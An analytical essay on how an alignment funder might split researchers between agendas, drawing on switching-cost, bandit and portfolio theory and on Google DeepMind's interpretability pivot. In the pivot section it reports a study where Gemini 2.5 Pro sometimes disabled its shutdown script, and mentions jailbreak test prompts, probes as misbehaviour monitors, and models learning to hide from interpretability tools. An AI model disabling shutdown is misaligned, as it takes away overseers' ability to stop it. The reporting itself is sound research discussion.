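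On these figures, the seven people the model assigns to B at c = 0.5 might be enough for a theoretical agenda but too few for an empirical one. Kenna and Berche recommend that small groups grow past critical mass and that funders then favour medium-sized groups over large ones. A foundation following this advice would either staff B past critical mass or leave it to someone else.

In these data, quality rises steadily with group size on both sides of the "critical mass", with no abrupt change at that value. *Academic research groups* (2015) acknowledges that several citation analyses found no evidence for a threshold at which poor groups become acceptable. Good groups also attract more people, which would produce some of the same pattern. Kenna and Berche think this cannot be the main explanation, because quality would then keep rising with size instead of levelling off.

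Other evidence favours small groups. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked British life scientists how many people worked in the groups they led, and counted the papers that 398 of these groups had published over five years. Doubling a group's size was associated with about 48% more papers and little difference in how often each paper was cited. Larger groups did not seem to be inefficient, since each extra member was associated with about two more papers, whatever the group's size. A leader with no staff would be expected to produce about ten papers, so output per person was higher in small groups, where the leader made up a larger share of the group.

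Kenna and Berche's groups contain many established academics, while Cook and colleagues' groups each have one leader with students and junior staff. Both results could hold in alignment if established researchers benefit from having several peers nearby and junior ones mostly need a good leader. In that case, seven people on agenda B would be worth much more if three or four of them could choose projects well than if only one could. Neither study measures whether a group solved the problem it was working on, which is what the foundation cares about.

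### When failure is ambiguous

In the model, everyone learns the truth about A at a single moment, but real evidence is rarely so clear. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who can work on several approaches to a problem, and can spend resources to think of new ones, without knowing which approaches are sound or how hard the problem is. A year without success could mean that the approach is unsound, or that it is sound but the problem is hard.

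Suppose an approach is 50% likely to be sound, and the problem is 50% likely to be hard. A sound approach succeeds within a year 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 20% of the time if it is hard. After one failed year, the approach is only 33% likely to be sound, and the problem is 60% likely to be hard. Because the problem is now more likely to be hard, every other approach also looks slower, including ones nobody has tried.

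Wu shows that the best policy alternates between trying new approaches and going back to abandoned ones. As failures accumulate, the solver becomes more convinced that the problem is hard. A hard problem justifies spending longer on each approach before giving up, so the early ones now seem to have had too little time. A solver who knew the difficulty from the start would never go back.

People in Wu's model can return to an old approach without a switching cost, but a research field incurs one because its specialists have moved and its tools have decayed. If the foundation moves all forty people off A and later decides that A deserved more time, it bears the switching cost twice. When the news is ambiguous, this risk is a further reason to keep a few people on an agenda that has disappointed, at least if they can keep its methods in working order.

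### What generalists are worth

The foundation could also hire generalists, who in this model have no switching cost but produce less than a specialist on either agenda. With p = 0.7 and t = 0.5, generalists should all start on A. If B turns out to be right, they move to it with half their time left.

If specialists would lose half their output by moving between agendas, an all-generalist workforce beats the best split of specialists as long as being generalists reduces its members' output by less than about 16%. If specialists could do nothing useful after moving, the limit is 33%. The limits for hiring any generalists alongside specialists are almost the same, at 17% in the first case and just over 33% in the second.

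Flexibility is valuable even when there is no benefit to spreading effort across agendas. If value is proportional to effort, specialists should all start on A, but generalists are still the better choice if they give up less than about 9% at c = 0.5, or 18% at c = 1. A funder who doubts the argument about diminishing returns therefore still has a reason to pay for adaptable people.

A late answer has the same effect as a high switching cost on the best split of specialists, but not on the value of generalists. A higher switching cost makes generalists' adaptability more valuable, while a later answer leaves them less time to use it. If the answer comes three-quarters of the way through, the 16% limit falls to 10% and the 33% limit falls to 20%.

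Real generalists also lose some output when they move. If they lose 10% of their remaining output, the 16% limit drops to about 14%. Nobody has measured how much less a generalist in alignment produces than a specialist, and the difference probably depends on the job. An engineer who can work on any empirical agenda may produce almost as much as a specialist, while the gap is probably larger for someone who chooses projects. A sensible workforce might therefore combine adaptable engineers with a few specialists on each agenda who can direct them.

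### Diversity as insurance

Hill and colleagues draw a similar lesson for science as a whole from the pivot penalty. Since society cannot count on redirecting scientists when an unexpected problem becomes urgent, it should support people in many areas so that some are already close to it.

The argument assumes that nobody can predict which subject will matter, that established specialists do better than newcomers who arrive in a hurry, and that a small group of specialists can help when the need comes, either by doing the work or by teaching the newcomers. The evidence for a pivot penalty supports the second assumption, though the penalty for moving within machine learning may be small.

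In the two-agenda model at c = 0.5, moving from everyone on A to the 83% split loses the equivalent of five researchers if A works and gains the equivalent of five if B works. A works more often, so the foundation gets less research on average. It accepts this as insurance because five extra researchers are worth more when they raise the total from ten to fifteen than from thirty-five to forty.

The most serious objection to spreading researchers across agendas is that each agenda may get too few people. Work on a backup agenda is wasted if it produces too little to solve the problem, and ten groups of four people may all be too small to ever finish anything. A defender could reply that four people who keep working on an agenda can train others, so that it reaches a useful size sooner after the news arrives. In the model, this would raise k for everyone who moves to B. The reply is more convincing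 when the news comes early enough for the training to help, and when those four people are good teachers.

Insurance also fails if both agendas go wrong for the same reason. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven alignment techniques across seven failure modes, the conditions under which a technique may not provide safety. They point out that combining techniques adds protection only to the extent that the techniques don't share failure modes. The same is true of research agendas, so a second agenda that shares A's main assumption provides little insurance, however different its daily work looks.

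Switching costs make it valuable to have researchers spread across different agendas, but they don't create that spread. If most researchers in a field have specialised in the same agenda, switching costs will keep them there, so someone has to support the less popular agendas before the need for them is obvious.

### Will researchers spread out by themselves?

Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) models scientists who neglect technologies that cannot yet earn them anything. Myers's simple teaching version has two periods and two technologies. Customers buy only the first technology now but may switch to the second later. A scientist divides their time between the two and is paid for an improvement only if customers want that technology and no rival has produced something better.

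If a rival surpasses a scientist's improvement to the alternative technology before customers want it, society loses less than the scientist does, because the rival's version builds on the earlier one. Suppose customers have a 50% chance of switching, rivals have an 80% chance of surpassing any improvement, and each improvement raises quality by 20%. Success on the alternative is then worth 9% as much to the scientist as success on the current technology, but 37% as much to society. Stronger competition widens this gap and leads scientists to put more time into the current technology, even though less would be better for society.

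Alignment researchers rarely sell improvements, but they could face a similar problem if journals, employers and funders reward work on whatever is popular now. A researcher who lays the groundwork for an unpopular agenda may get little credit if others have improved on the work by the time the agenda becomes important. The argument is weaker for people who mainly want to reduce risk, since they benefit from good work on B whoever does it. It is also weaker where a philanthropic funder will pay for B before anyone needs it. Wu finds a related problem when a funder pays for success. An entrepreneur who must share the reward with an investor tries fewer new approaches than would be best for the two of them together, and spends too long on each.

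Switching costs partly correct this imbalance, so Myers would like to see research on how close real scientists' switching costs are to the socially best level. Until someone does that research, a funder can't assume that making researchers more mobile would improve the field's portfolio.

Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, doubts that fear of competition is what keeps people out of alternative technologies. Kortum's example is the electric car, which poor batteries held back. Better batteries required a large group of talented people who could learn from one another, and more researchers in the subject would have attracted others. Kortum says the problem is "not too much competition but lack of a critical mass". Kortum admits this is speculative. The argument fits the evidence that collaborators help scientists enter distant subjects, although competition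 drove some American mathematicians out of fields where Soviet émigrés were strong.

Kortum also shows that Acemoglu's result is not quite an argument for diversity. In Kortum's simplified version of the model, discoveries come more easily in the alternative technology because fewer people have looked for them. Researchers following their own interests divide themselves between the two technologies, but a planner who cares enough about the future, and thinks a switch likely enough, would put everyone on the alternative. Both versions imply that researchers do too little work on the alternative, but in Kortum's the best portfolio is less diverse than the one they choose.

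A funder could learn which force is stronger by paying for a first group on agenda B, large enough to include several people who can choose projects, and watching whether other researchers join. If they join without special grants, Kortum is probably right and the funder can reduce its support once the group is established. If they stay away, or the people already on B begin to leave, the funder will have to keep paying for as long as it wants agenda B covered.

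## When a switch is worth its cost

By the time the foundation's staff lose confidence in agenda A, it is too late to change the starting split, and their forty researchers have specialised. Each researcher could continue with A without interruption, or stop to learn B and produce more later. The better choice depends largely on how much time is left.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose a researcher has T years left in which their work can still be useful. On A they produce research worth a per year. On B they would produce b per year, but only after a ramp-up time of r years in which they produce nothing. Staying gives aT and switching gives b(T − r), so switching pays only if

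b / a > T / (T − r)

With a ramp-up time of one year and five years left, agenda B has to be more than 1.25 times as valuable per year as agenda A to justify a switch from A. With two years left, it has to be more than twice as valuable. With one year left, no switch is worthwhile, however good B is.

Most people produce something while they learn. If they average a share s of their full output during ramp-up, the ratio falls to T / (T − (1 − s)r). The table shows how much B must be worth per year, relative to A, to justify a switch.

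| Years left | 3 months, no output | 1 year, half output | 1 year, no output | 3 years, no output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 2.00 | Never |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.43 |

A lasting drop in quality raises these figures. If the researcher never produces more than 90% of what established specialists on B produce, and b is the specialists' output, every entry is divided by 0.9. The 1.25 becomes 1.39, and the ratio never falls below 1.11, however much time the researcher has.

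Short AI timelines, meaning the expectation that very powerful AI will arrive soon, weaken the case for some moves much more than others. Someone who expects two useful years should still move between neighbouring empirical agendas for a modest gain, but should not start on agent foundations if it would take them three years to become productive. Delay also weakens the case for moving, because it leaves less time to make up for the ramp-up. If agenda B is worth 1.4 times as much as agenda A and the ramp-up takes a year without output, switching produces more value only when more than three and a half years remain. A foundation that has five years and spends two of them deciding would therefore no longer gain from the switch.

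Nobody knows T, but *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* (Banks and Sundaram, 1994) gives a version of the rule for an uncertain deadline. When both payoffs are known and each period's payoff counts δ times as much as the one before, a researcher should switch only if b − c(1 − δ) > a, where c is the cost of switching. Here δ can stand for the chance of another useful year. If δ is 0.8, the researcher can expect five useful years on average. If the switching cost is a year's output on B, c equals b and the rule becomes b / a > 1/δ. The threshold is then 1.25, the same as for a deadline known to be five years away.

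If the deadline is certain to come after the ramp-up, the ratio depends on the average number of years left. A researcher who thinks two years and twelve years are equally likely should use seven, which gives a ratio of 1.17, whereas using two years alone would give 2. This assumes that a year's work is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. Researchers who think their work matters more if AI arrives early should give the shorter deadline more weight.

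### The range of inaction

If exactly one agenda works and the two would be equally valuable, b / a is the odds that B is the right one. With five years left and a one-year ramp-up in either direction, researchers on A should switch when they think B has more than a 56% chance of being right. Researchers on B should switch when they think that chance is below 44%. Everyone should stay put between 44% and 56%, which is the range of inaction. Two equally able people who agree about all the evidence can therefore sensibly work on different agendas because they started on different ones.

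With two years left, the range widens to between 33% and 67%. It can also be lopsided if B takes longer to learn than A. If B takes three years and A takes one, the range with five years left is 44% to 71%. All these figures treat the move as final, so the risk of having to move back is a reason to wait for somewhat stronger evidence.

Economists worked out the theory of such ranges for investors. Without trading costs, an investor should rebalance whenever prices move. Constantinides, in *Capital Market Equilibrium with Transaction Costs* (1986), and Davis and Norman, in *Portfolio Selection with Transaction Costs* (1990), studied investors who lose a percentage of every trade. These investors do best to leave the portfolio alone while its mix of assets stays within a certain range. When the mix reaches the edge, they should trade just enough to keep it from leaving the range.

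According to *Portfolio Choice with Transaction Costs*, a review by Guasoni and Muhle-Karbe (2012), even small costs justify large departures from the ideal mix, and the investor loses little by tolerating them. The loss is small because value changes little near the best mix. The range of departures worth tolerating grows roughly with the cube root of the cost, so cutting the cost to an eighth only halves the range.

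The foundation's portfolio has the same property. Suppose each doubling of effort on whichever agenda turns out to work adds the same value, and the two agendas are equally likely to work, so that 20 people on each would be ideal. With five years left and a one-year ramp-up, the foundation should leave any split between 18–22 and 22–18 alone. Staying at 22–18 loses the equivalent of 0.5% of its total effort. With two years left, it should leave any split between 14–26 and 26–14 alone, although the most uneven of these lose nearly 5%.

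A shorter horizon has the same effect on investors. *Multiperiod portfolio optimization with multiple risky assets and general transaction costs* (Mei, DeMiguel and Nogales, 2016) gives an exact formula for the no-trade region when costs are proportional to the amount traded. If the investor does not discount the future, halving the number of periods doubles the region's width, because each trade has half as long to recover its cost.

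### Rare large moves and slow steady ones

When a move is worth making, how far to go depends on how the cost grows with the size of the move. Dybvig (2005), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Rebalancing with Transaction Costs*, compares two cases. If every unit traded costs the same, the investor should trade only to the edge of the region where no trade is worthwhile, because going further towards the ideal portfolio would gain less than it cost. If the cost is fixed whatever the size of the trade, the investor should go all the way to the ideal or not trade at all.

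Suppose the foundation has 30 people on A and 10 on B when the agendas become equally likely to work. If switching took no time, the foundation should move ten people to B. If each mover loses one of the five remaining years, it should move nine, and if each loses one of two remaining years, it should move five.

An individual researcher's switching cost is mostly fixed, because learning agenda B takes about as long whether they will spend half or all of their time on it. Individuals should therefore switch rarely, and when they do, they should usually switch completely. A team that has to replace its codebase before anyone can work on B is in a similar position.

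A third case is a cost that rises faster than the size of the move. Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen (2013), in *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs*, assume quadratic costs, so that a trade twice as large costs four times as much. Ten small trades are then much cheaper than one large one. The best policy is to close a fixed fraction of the gap in every period:

new portfolio = (1 − m) × old portfolio + m × aim

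The fraction m is the share of the remaining gap closed each period, and it is smaller when trading is more expensive. With m at 0.3, a foundation that has 30 people on agenda A and aims for 20 would go to 27 after one period, about 25 after two and 23 after three. It keeps moving people however small the gap gets, so there is no range of inaction.

Across a whole field, the switching cost per person plausibly rises as more people move. The first volunteers for B are likely to be the people whose skills fit it best, and B's few experienced researchers can supervise ten newcomers more easily than forty. A field may therefore do best to move a few people a year, starting with those who have least to learn, even though each person switches rarely and completely. If a deadline is near, the field has less room to move slowly, since people who switch in the last year may never become productive.

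The foundation's target should reflect the ideal allocation in later years as well as the current one. In Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen's model, the investor aims for a weighted average of the portfolio that is ideal now and the portfolios likely to be ideal later. Suppose today's ideal gets 30% of the weight. If the ideal number of people on B is 10 this year and 20 in every later year, the foundation should aim for 17. If the ideal is 20 this year and 10 afterwards, it should aim for 13. Investors in the model therefore respond more to signals that last. In a test on commodity futures, the strategy earned about 20% more return per unit of risk, after trading costs, than the best strategy based on only one period ahead.

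Looking ahead is less useful to a funder than to an investor, who can often predict that an unusually good opportunity will fade. A funder who expects to become more confident in agenda B next year should already be more confident in it now. Looking ahead does help with foreseeable changes in circumstances, for instance if B needs models that will not exist for another year.

### Finding out which agenda is better

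Investors in these models know how good each opportunity is on average, whereas researchers often have to work on an agenda to find out. Mathematicians study this kind of choice as a bandit problem, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A player repeatedly picks one of several options of unknown value and learns about each by picking it.

Gittins and Jones proved in 1974 that, in one version of the multi-armed bandit problem without switching costs, the player does best by giving each option a score, now called the Gittins index, and always picking the highest. The score is the guaranteed reward that would make the player indifferent between taking it now and trying the option a while longer. An option's score does not depend on the other options, so a funder in this situation could score each agenda separately and back the highest-scoring one.

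Banks and Sundaram proved that when switching is costly, no rule that scores each option separately and picks the highest score is always optimal. This holds even if every switch costs the same and an option can have a different score while it is in use. Suppose a funder is supporting option A and considering option B. The cost of returning to A is a reason to stay if B is a gamble, but it is irrelevant if B is certain to be better, because the funder will not go back. A's score would therefore have to depend on which option the funder was comparing it with.

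In the counterexample, the player's current option has a 3 in 17 chance of being good, which means it pays 1 every period; otherwise it always pays nothing. A rival option has a 54% chance of being good. Trying an option for one period shows whether it is good, a switch costs 0.5, and each period counts half as much as the one before. Switching immediately is worth 0.58, while giving the current option one more period and leaving only if it fails is worth 0.59. But any scores that give the right answer when one of the options is certain would rank the rival first, so a player who followed them would switch immediately and do slightly worse.

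Even without switching costs, research does not fit the original theorem well. Gittins and Jones assumed that the options are independent, that an option doesn't change while the player ignores it, and that the game goes on for ever with constant discounting. In alignment, a result about one agenda can change opinions of another, other groups keep working on B while the foundation ignores it, and the time left may be short. Banks and Sundaram show only that ranking sometimes gives the wrong answer, so a good ranking could still be nearly right most of the time.

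A funder can do better than a single ranking of agendas. *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* builds on a method from 1996 that gives each project a "continuation index" and a "switching index", which together partly describe the best policy. The foundation could similarly rate B twice, once for people already working on it and once for people who would have to learn it. It can also make it easier for researchers to return to an agenda they have left. Banks and Sundaram note that a simple ranking is optimal again if the player incurs a switching cost only on first using an option. Researchers who keep A's code running after they leave are closer to that case.

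Switching costs also slow learning. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) measures this by regret, which is a player's total losses, including switching costs, minus the losses from sticking with the single option that turned out best. For the worst possible sequence of losses, the lowest regret a player can guarantee over T rounds grows like T^(1/2) without switching costs. If each switch adds one unit of loss, it grows like T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants as well, a player needs about 100 rounds to bring average regret down to 0.1 per round without switching costs, and about 1,000 with them.

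The proof uses a sequence in which all the options get better and worse together, while one is always slightly better than the rest. A player who does badly with one option cannot tell, without switching, whether that option is worse than the others or all of them are doing badly. Disappointing results in alignment can be ambiguous in much the same way, as in Wu's model.

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) settled the exact rate, (T / log T)^(2/3), for a fixed number of options. The method that achieves it gives extra weight to results from just before and after a switch, when general conditions have had little time to change. Researchers who have recently moved from agenda A to agenda B can offer a similar comparison, though their first results on B will probably make B look worse than it is.

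The T^(2/3) rate depends on assumptions that research meets only in part. It assumes that an adversary makes the results as misleading as possible, which nobody does in research. Dekel and colleagues point out that if the noise in each round were independent, the player could find the best option by trying each one for long enough, with at most k − 1 switches among k options. A researcher also makes perhaps three or four choices of agenda in a career, too few for a growth rate over thousands of rounds to be much of a guide.

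The player in this problem also sees only the results of the option they chose, whereas researchers can read one another's papers. If the player could see every option's results, regret would grow like T^(1/2) even with switching costs. *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs* (Cheng, Zhou and Ji, 2023) examines the cases in between, where the player gets some extra observations of other options without switching to them. The rate improves only once there are more than about T^(2/3) of these observations, or roughly 100 over 1,000 rounds. With about 1,000, regret grows like T^(1/2), as it would if switching were free.

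The foundation may therefore learn about B more cheaply by paying people who already work on it to run and publish decisive experiments than by sending its own staff to work on it. Published results are an imperfect substitute because groups report successes more readily than failures. A grant that requires publication in either case would help.

### Switching costs, sunk costs and loyalty

The ratio T / (T − r) does not include the years a researcher has already spent on A. Those years matter only through their lasting effects, such as skills that raise output on A now. A researcher who says "I can't leave after eight years" may mean that learning B would take two years, which is a real switching cost. Or they may be reluctant to admit that the eight years were wasted. That would be sunk-cost reasoning, because no future choice can recover those years.

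A researcher can test whether the switching cost justifies staying with agenda A by imagining a newcomer who has the same skills, tools and evidence but no history with A. If the newcomer would also stay, the switching cost is a good enough reason to stay. If the newcomer would leave, something about the researcher's past is keeping them there.

A newcomer's choice is a guide to what a veteran should do only if the two have the same skills. In a model by Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), people get better at a technology by using it and lose some expertise when they change to a better one. Someone very skilled with the old technology may rationally never switch, while someone less skilled does and eventually overtakes them. New graduates' preference for agenda B is therefore no evidence that agenda A's veterans are being irrational. *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Karp and Lee,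 2000) shows that this overtaking cannot happen if everyone cares enough about the future. Refusing to switch is thus harder to defend for a veteran with twenty useful years ahead than for one with three.

Career interest is trickier, because a researcher's reputation is useful for the research as well as for the researcher. It helps to imagine the newcomer first with the researcher's standing in the field and then without it. If the newcomer would stay only with that standing, the next question is whether it benefits the work. Good students and collaborators who come because of it add to research on A. Invitations and job security mainly benefit the researcher, so a funder could reasonably offer a longer grant to compensate for their loss.

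Company mergers provide something close to a real newcomer test. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studied mergers in which the buyer promised a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose between signing and completion, the buyer ended up paying more without choosing to. Buyers that had paid more were slower to sell the acquired business. The rate of sale was 8% to 9% lower at the 75th percentile of these chance increases than at the 25th. Market movements after completion, which could not affect the price paid, had no such effect.

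The effect shrank by 30% to 50% after the chief executive who had made the purchase left. A successor inherits the business without having chosen to buy it, so Guenzel attributes much of the effect to the psychology of the original buyer. But at least half of the effect remained, which suggests that appointing a new team leader would not remove all of the attachment to A. Researchers are not chief executives, and the bias does not appear in every setting. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found no standard sunk-cost bias when people in an experiment decided whether to put more money into a project they had already invested in.

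Loyalty to colleagues can have a similar effect. Guenzel, Hamilton and Malmendier (2023) found that new chief executives made more layoffs than their predecessors, and that these layoffs raised shareholder value. Executives became more reluctant to lay people off as they formed more connections inside the firm. A team leader may keep A going out of kindness, to protect its junior staff, but the foundation could protect them more directly by paying for their retraining.

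Loyalty to a method is harder to detect, because it can change how a person reads the evidence. A researcher asked what an imaginary newcomer would conclude from the same evidence may just give their own opinion. The foundation should instead ask a real person with similar skills who has never worked on A.

### Persistence and inertia

A defender of A can reply that hard research usually looks like failure until it succeeds. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks through years when most machine-learning researchers preferred other methods. Their approach now underlies nearly all modern AI. A funder who applied the break-even ratio every year might have moved them to a more popular approach.

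The argument for staying with an agenda that hasn't yet succeeded is strongest when nobody expected quick success. Suppose agenda A has a 50% chance of being sound, and a sound agenda has a 10% chance of succeeding in any given year. After five years without success, A still has a 37% chance of being sound, and after ten years 26%. If a sound agenda had a 50% chance of succeeding each year, A would have only a 3% chance of being sound after five years without success, and the same record could be a reason to leave.

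Famous cases of persistence are a biased sample, because people who persist with a bad idea for thirty years rarely become famous. Growing skill doesn't fully justify persisting either. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, there is a limit to how productive anyone can become with each technology, so practice alone eventually stops helping.

Better evidence comes from what researchers learn when they fail. If each attempt on A fails for a different reason that the team can explain, and the next attempt gets further, the team is probably making progress. If the same obstacle stops every attempt and the promised date keeps moving back, the team is more likely continuing out of inertia. Another good sign is that able people who know about the failures and have other offers still choose to join. Easy funding for A or a famous leader could also attract them, so the foundation should ask why they joined.

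Measures of an agenda's progress must be able to show failure. Google DeepMind's interpretability team discovered late that some of its measures had given it little information, and years of good scores on such a measure would not justify staying with an agenda.

Before the next grant, the foundation could ask A's researchers to name an intermediate result that a sound approach should produce within a year. Suppose they agree that it would appear 80% of the time if A is sound and 20% of the time if it is not. If it fails to appear, A's chance of being sound falls from 50% to 20%. If the foundation instead waited for final success, which a sound A would have a 10% chance of reaching each year, a year without success would lower A's chance of being sound only to 47%. Suppose B has a 40% chance of being sound, would be just as valuable, and takes a year to learn, with five years left. After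 the missing result, B's 40% would justify a move, because B would need only a 25% chance of being sound to be worth the switch. After a year of waiting without success, it would need a 59% chance, so the researchers should stay on A.

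## Alignment teams that have changed agenda

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested its own agenda in a similar way. It had been using sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into readable features, and it picked a practical task on which they should do well if they were as promising as the team hoped. They did worse than a much simpler method, and nine months later the team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Anthropic's interpretability team and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have also changed direction, and OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team. The reasons for these changes and the resulting losses were very different.

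### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In spring 2024 Google DeepMind's team mainly wanted to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and do more basic science on the autoencoders themselves. It hoped this work would lead to an interpretable description of any activity inside a model, which would have made much other interpretability work easier. The team judged an autoencoder mainly by how accurately it could reconstruct the model's activity from a given number of features. Its researchers found designs that scored better, but perfect reconstruction looked unattainable, and nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features became useful.

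In the team's December 2025 statement, Nanda, Smith and colleagues admit that in the six months after Anthropic published an influential paper on the technique in October 2023, they learned little about whether this hope was realistic. Nanda (2025) says much the same about the first half of 2024 in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

The team made more progress once it asked what the features could be used for. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others that differed in several ways. Some harmful test prompts came with new jailbreaks, instructions meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless ones contained alarming text but asked the model only to repeat it in capital letters or suggest synonyms.

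The comparison was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the model's internal activity goes with harmful requests. The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to cope better with such prompts, because it would be less likely to pick up irrelevant details of the training set. A classifier that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 handled familiar kinds of prompt well but did distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

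The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself. This probe did worse on new prompts too, so the autoencoder was apparently discarding useful information. The autoencoder's one success was that its features quickly exposed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets, which the team then removed. This made the comparison slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the probe trained on the original activity also benefited from the cleaner data.

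Smith and colleagues found these results disheartening but did not think they justified a change of direction on their own. Other groups' results helped to persuade them. Kantamneni and Engels (2025), then at MIT, had tried similar classifiers with scarce data, unbalanced classes and mislabelled examples, and the classifiers did worse than ordinary methods. Even for spotting faults in a dataset, simpler tools did about as well. Researchers elsewhere had been disappointed when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model or to steer its behaviour. If autoencoders were a major advance, somebody should have been able to find tasks where they clearly outperformed other methods, even though any one failure might have been due to a badly chosen task.

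The team stopped giving priority to basic research on autoencoders, though it said it might return to it if someone fixed their main flaws. It planned to compare versions of a model, study models trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. Four months later, in July 2025, members of the team published a study of why models sometimes resist being shut down.

The slow part came before the switch. Seventeen months passed between Anthropic's paper and the March 2025 results, and for much of that time the team was improving scores that did little to show whether it should continue. In the terms of the two-agenda model, the evidence for switching came late, but the switching cost looks small. A practical test in early 2024 might have saved the team more time than any retraining programme.

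### What the team could still use

In the shutdown study, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and warned that it would shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Examining the internals of such a large model would have been expensive, so the team started by reading its written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

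Nanda, Smith and colleagues claim that the "skills, tools and tastes" of interpretability researchers transfer well to problems like this one. They point to experience in working with models' internals, explaining strange behaviour in depth, and testing several hypotheses when nobody knows the right answer. In a companion post, the Google DeepMind team describes where it hopes to use these skills. For example, if a model puts a security flaw into important code, interpretability researchers could investigate whether it was scheming or confused. They could also help other safety researchers see what their training methods changed inside a model.

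The team also wants to use linear probes, which had outperformed its autoencoders, to build low-compute monitors for misbehaviour. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes".

The claim that skills transferred is plausible, but the team chose problems that suited interpretability researchers, which made transfer easier. It acknowledges, for instance, that interpretability researchers have only a limited advantage in AI control, the attempt to get useful work safely out of models that may be hostile. Like the physicists in Gautheron's study, the team moved to where it had least to learn, so its experience is weak evidence about whether the same people could do good work on debate or agent foundations.

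Taste is the least convincing item on the list. Nanda, Smith and colleagues admit that interpretability researchers, themselves included, have a strong bias towards fancy and intellectually satisfying methods. They now try prompting and probes first, and aim to check after two weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress. So they had to unlearn some of their taste. Their skill at tuning autoencoders also became less valuable, but it is still of some use because they think autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of.

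Nobody has given the same problems to good machine-learning engineers with no background in interpretability. They might have noticed the same confusion by reading Gemini's reasoning.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

The team calls its new approach pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers choose a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then measure progress on a related task they can study in today's models. They still regard full reverse engineering as one reasonable bet among several, but think an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere.

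One person who replied to the December statement objected that choosing projects by their expected impact within ten years steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. The team agrees that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs and that some of the field should do it. Its members disagree about how much, but the team thinks interpretability already has too much curiosity-driven research, because many researchers find it the most appealing work.

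A longstanding critic of the field made almost the opposite complaint, that the search for mechanisms had dominated for years and its disappointing outcome was foreseeable. If so, the field's main mistake was putting too many people on one agenda at the start, and easier switching would only have limited the damage. But the critic's record on this one agenda is weak evidence that anyone could have chosen the right mix of agendas in advance.

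Four days after the statement, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team defended the older goal in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It compares studying a model's behaviour from outside to debugging software by printing a few messages, and fully understanding the model to using a proper debugger. It also argues that understanding why a safety method works would help researchers predict whether it will keep working in future systems, which may be very different from current ones.

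The essay argues that ambitious research already has good feedback. Researchers can disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the model still behaves the same way. A circuit found in 2022 for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, OpenAI finds these circuits in models it trains from scratch to be easier to interpret, so the comparison makes the new method look better than it is.

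Every existing interpretability technique scores zero on the strictest measures the author can think of, so the author recommends starting with weaker measures and gradually making them stricter. This is reasonable as long as the weaker measures track something important. DeepMind's team had scores that kept improving but learned little from them.

One critic replied that no human could hold all the detail of a large AI system in mind. Models can also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes experiments harder to interpret. The same critic still wanted the field to pursue most of this work. A supporter objected to the pragmatic side's approach, arguing that if developers use an interpretability tool to correct a model, they also give it an incentive to hide whatever the tool detects. Deeper understanding might let them fix the cause instead.

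*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critique, objects to judging interpretability tools by a chosen practical measure. Nanda, Smith and colleagues accept part of this worry. For example, a lie detector that only detected open admissions could score very well on a badly designed test and still miss strategic deception. They recommend regularly checking for ways the task could diverge from the goal, but this helps only if researchers can imagine the relevant failures.

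The disagreement depends partly on how much time is left before very powerful AI arrives. The supporter of ambitious work calls an agenda promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. DeepMind's team thinks very powerful AI is likely enough within two to five years that it favours work that would be useful by then. But the team would want frequent feedback even if it had twenty years, so longer timelines alone would not resolve the disagreement.

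The case for ambitious work has also changed since the team changed agenda. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that much of the field adopted sparse autoencoders because it misread early evidence. Researchers had found neurons in an image model that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily and that researchers must untangle them before studying them. Cammarata attributes most of the confusion to flaws in that model's design, made worse by weak tools. With ordinary design improvements, and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the model's last layer are easy to interpret.

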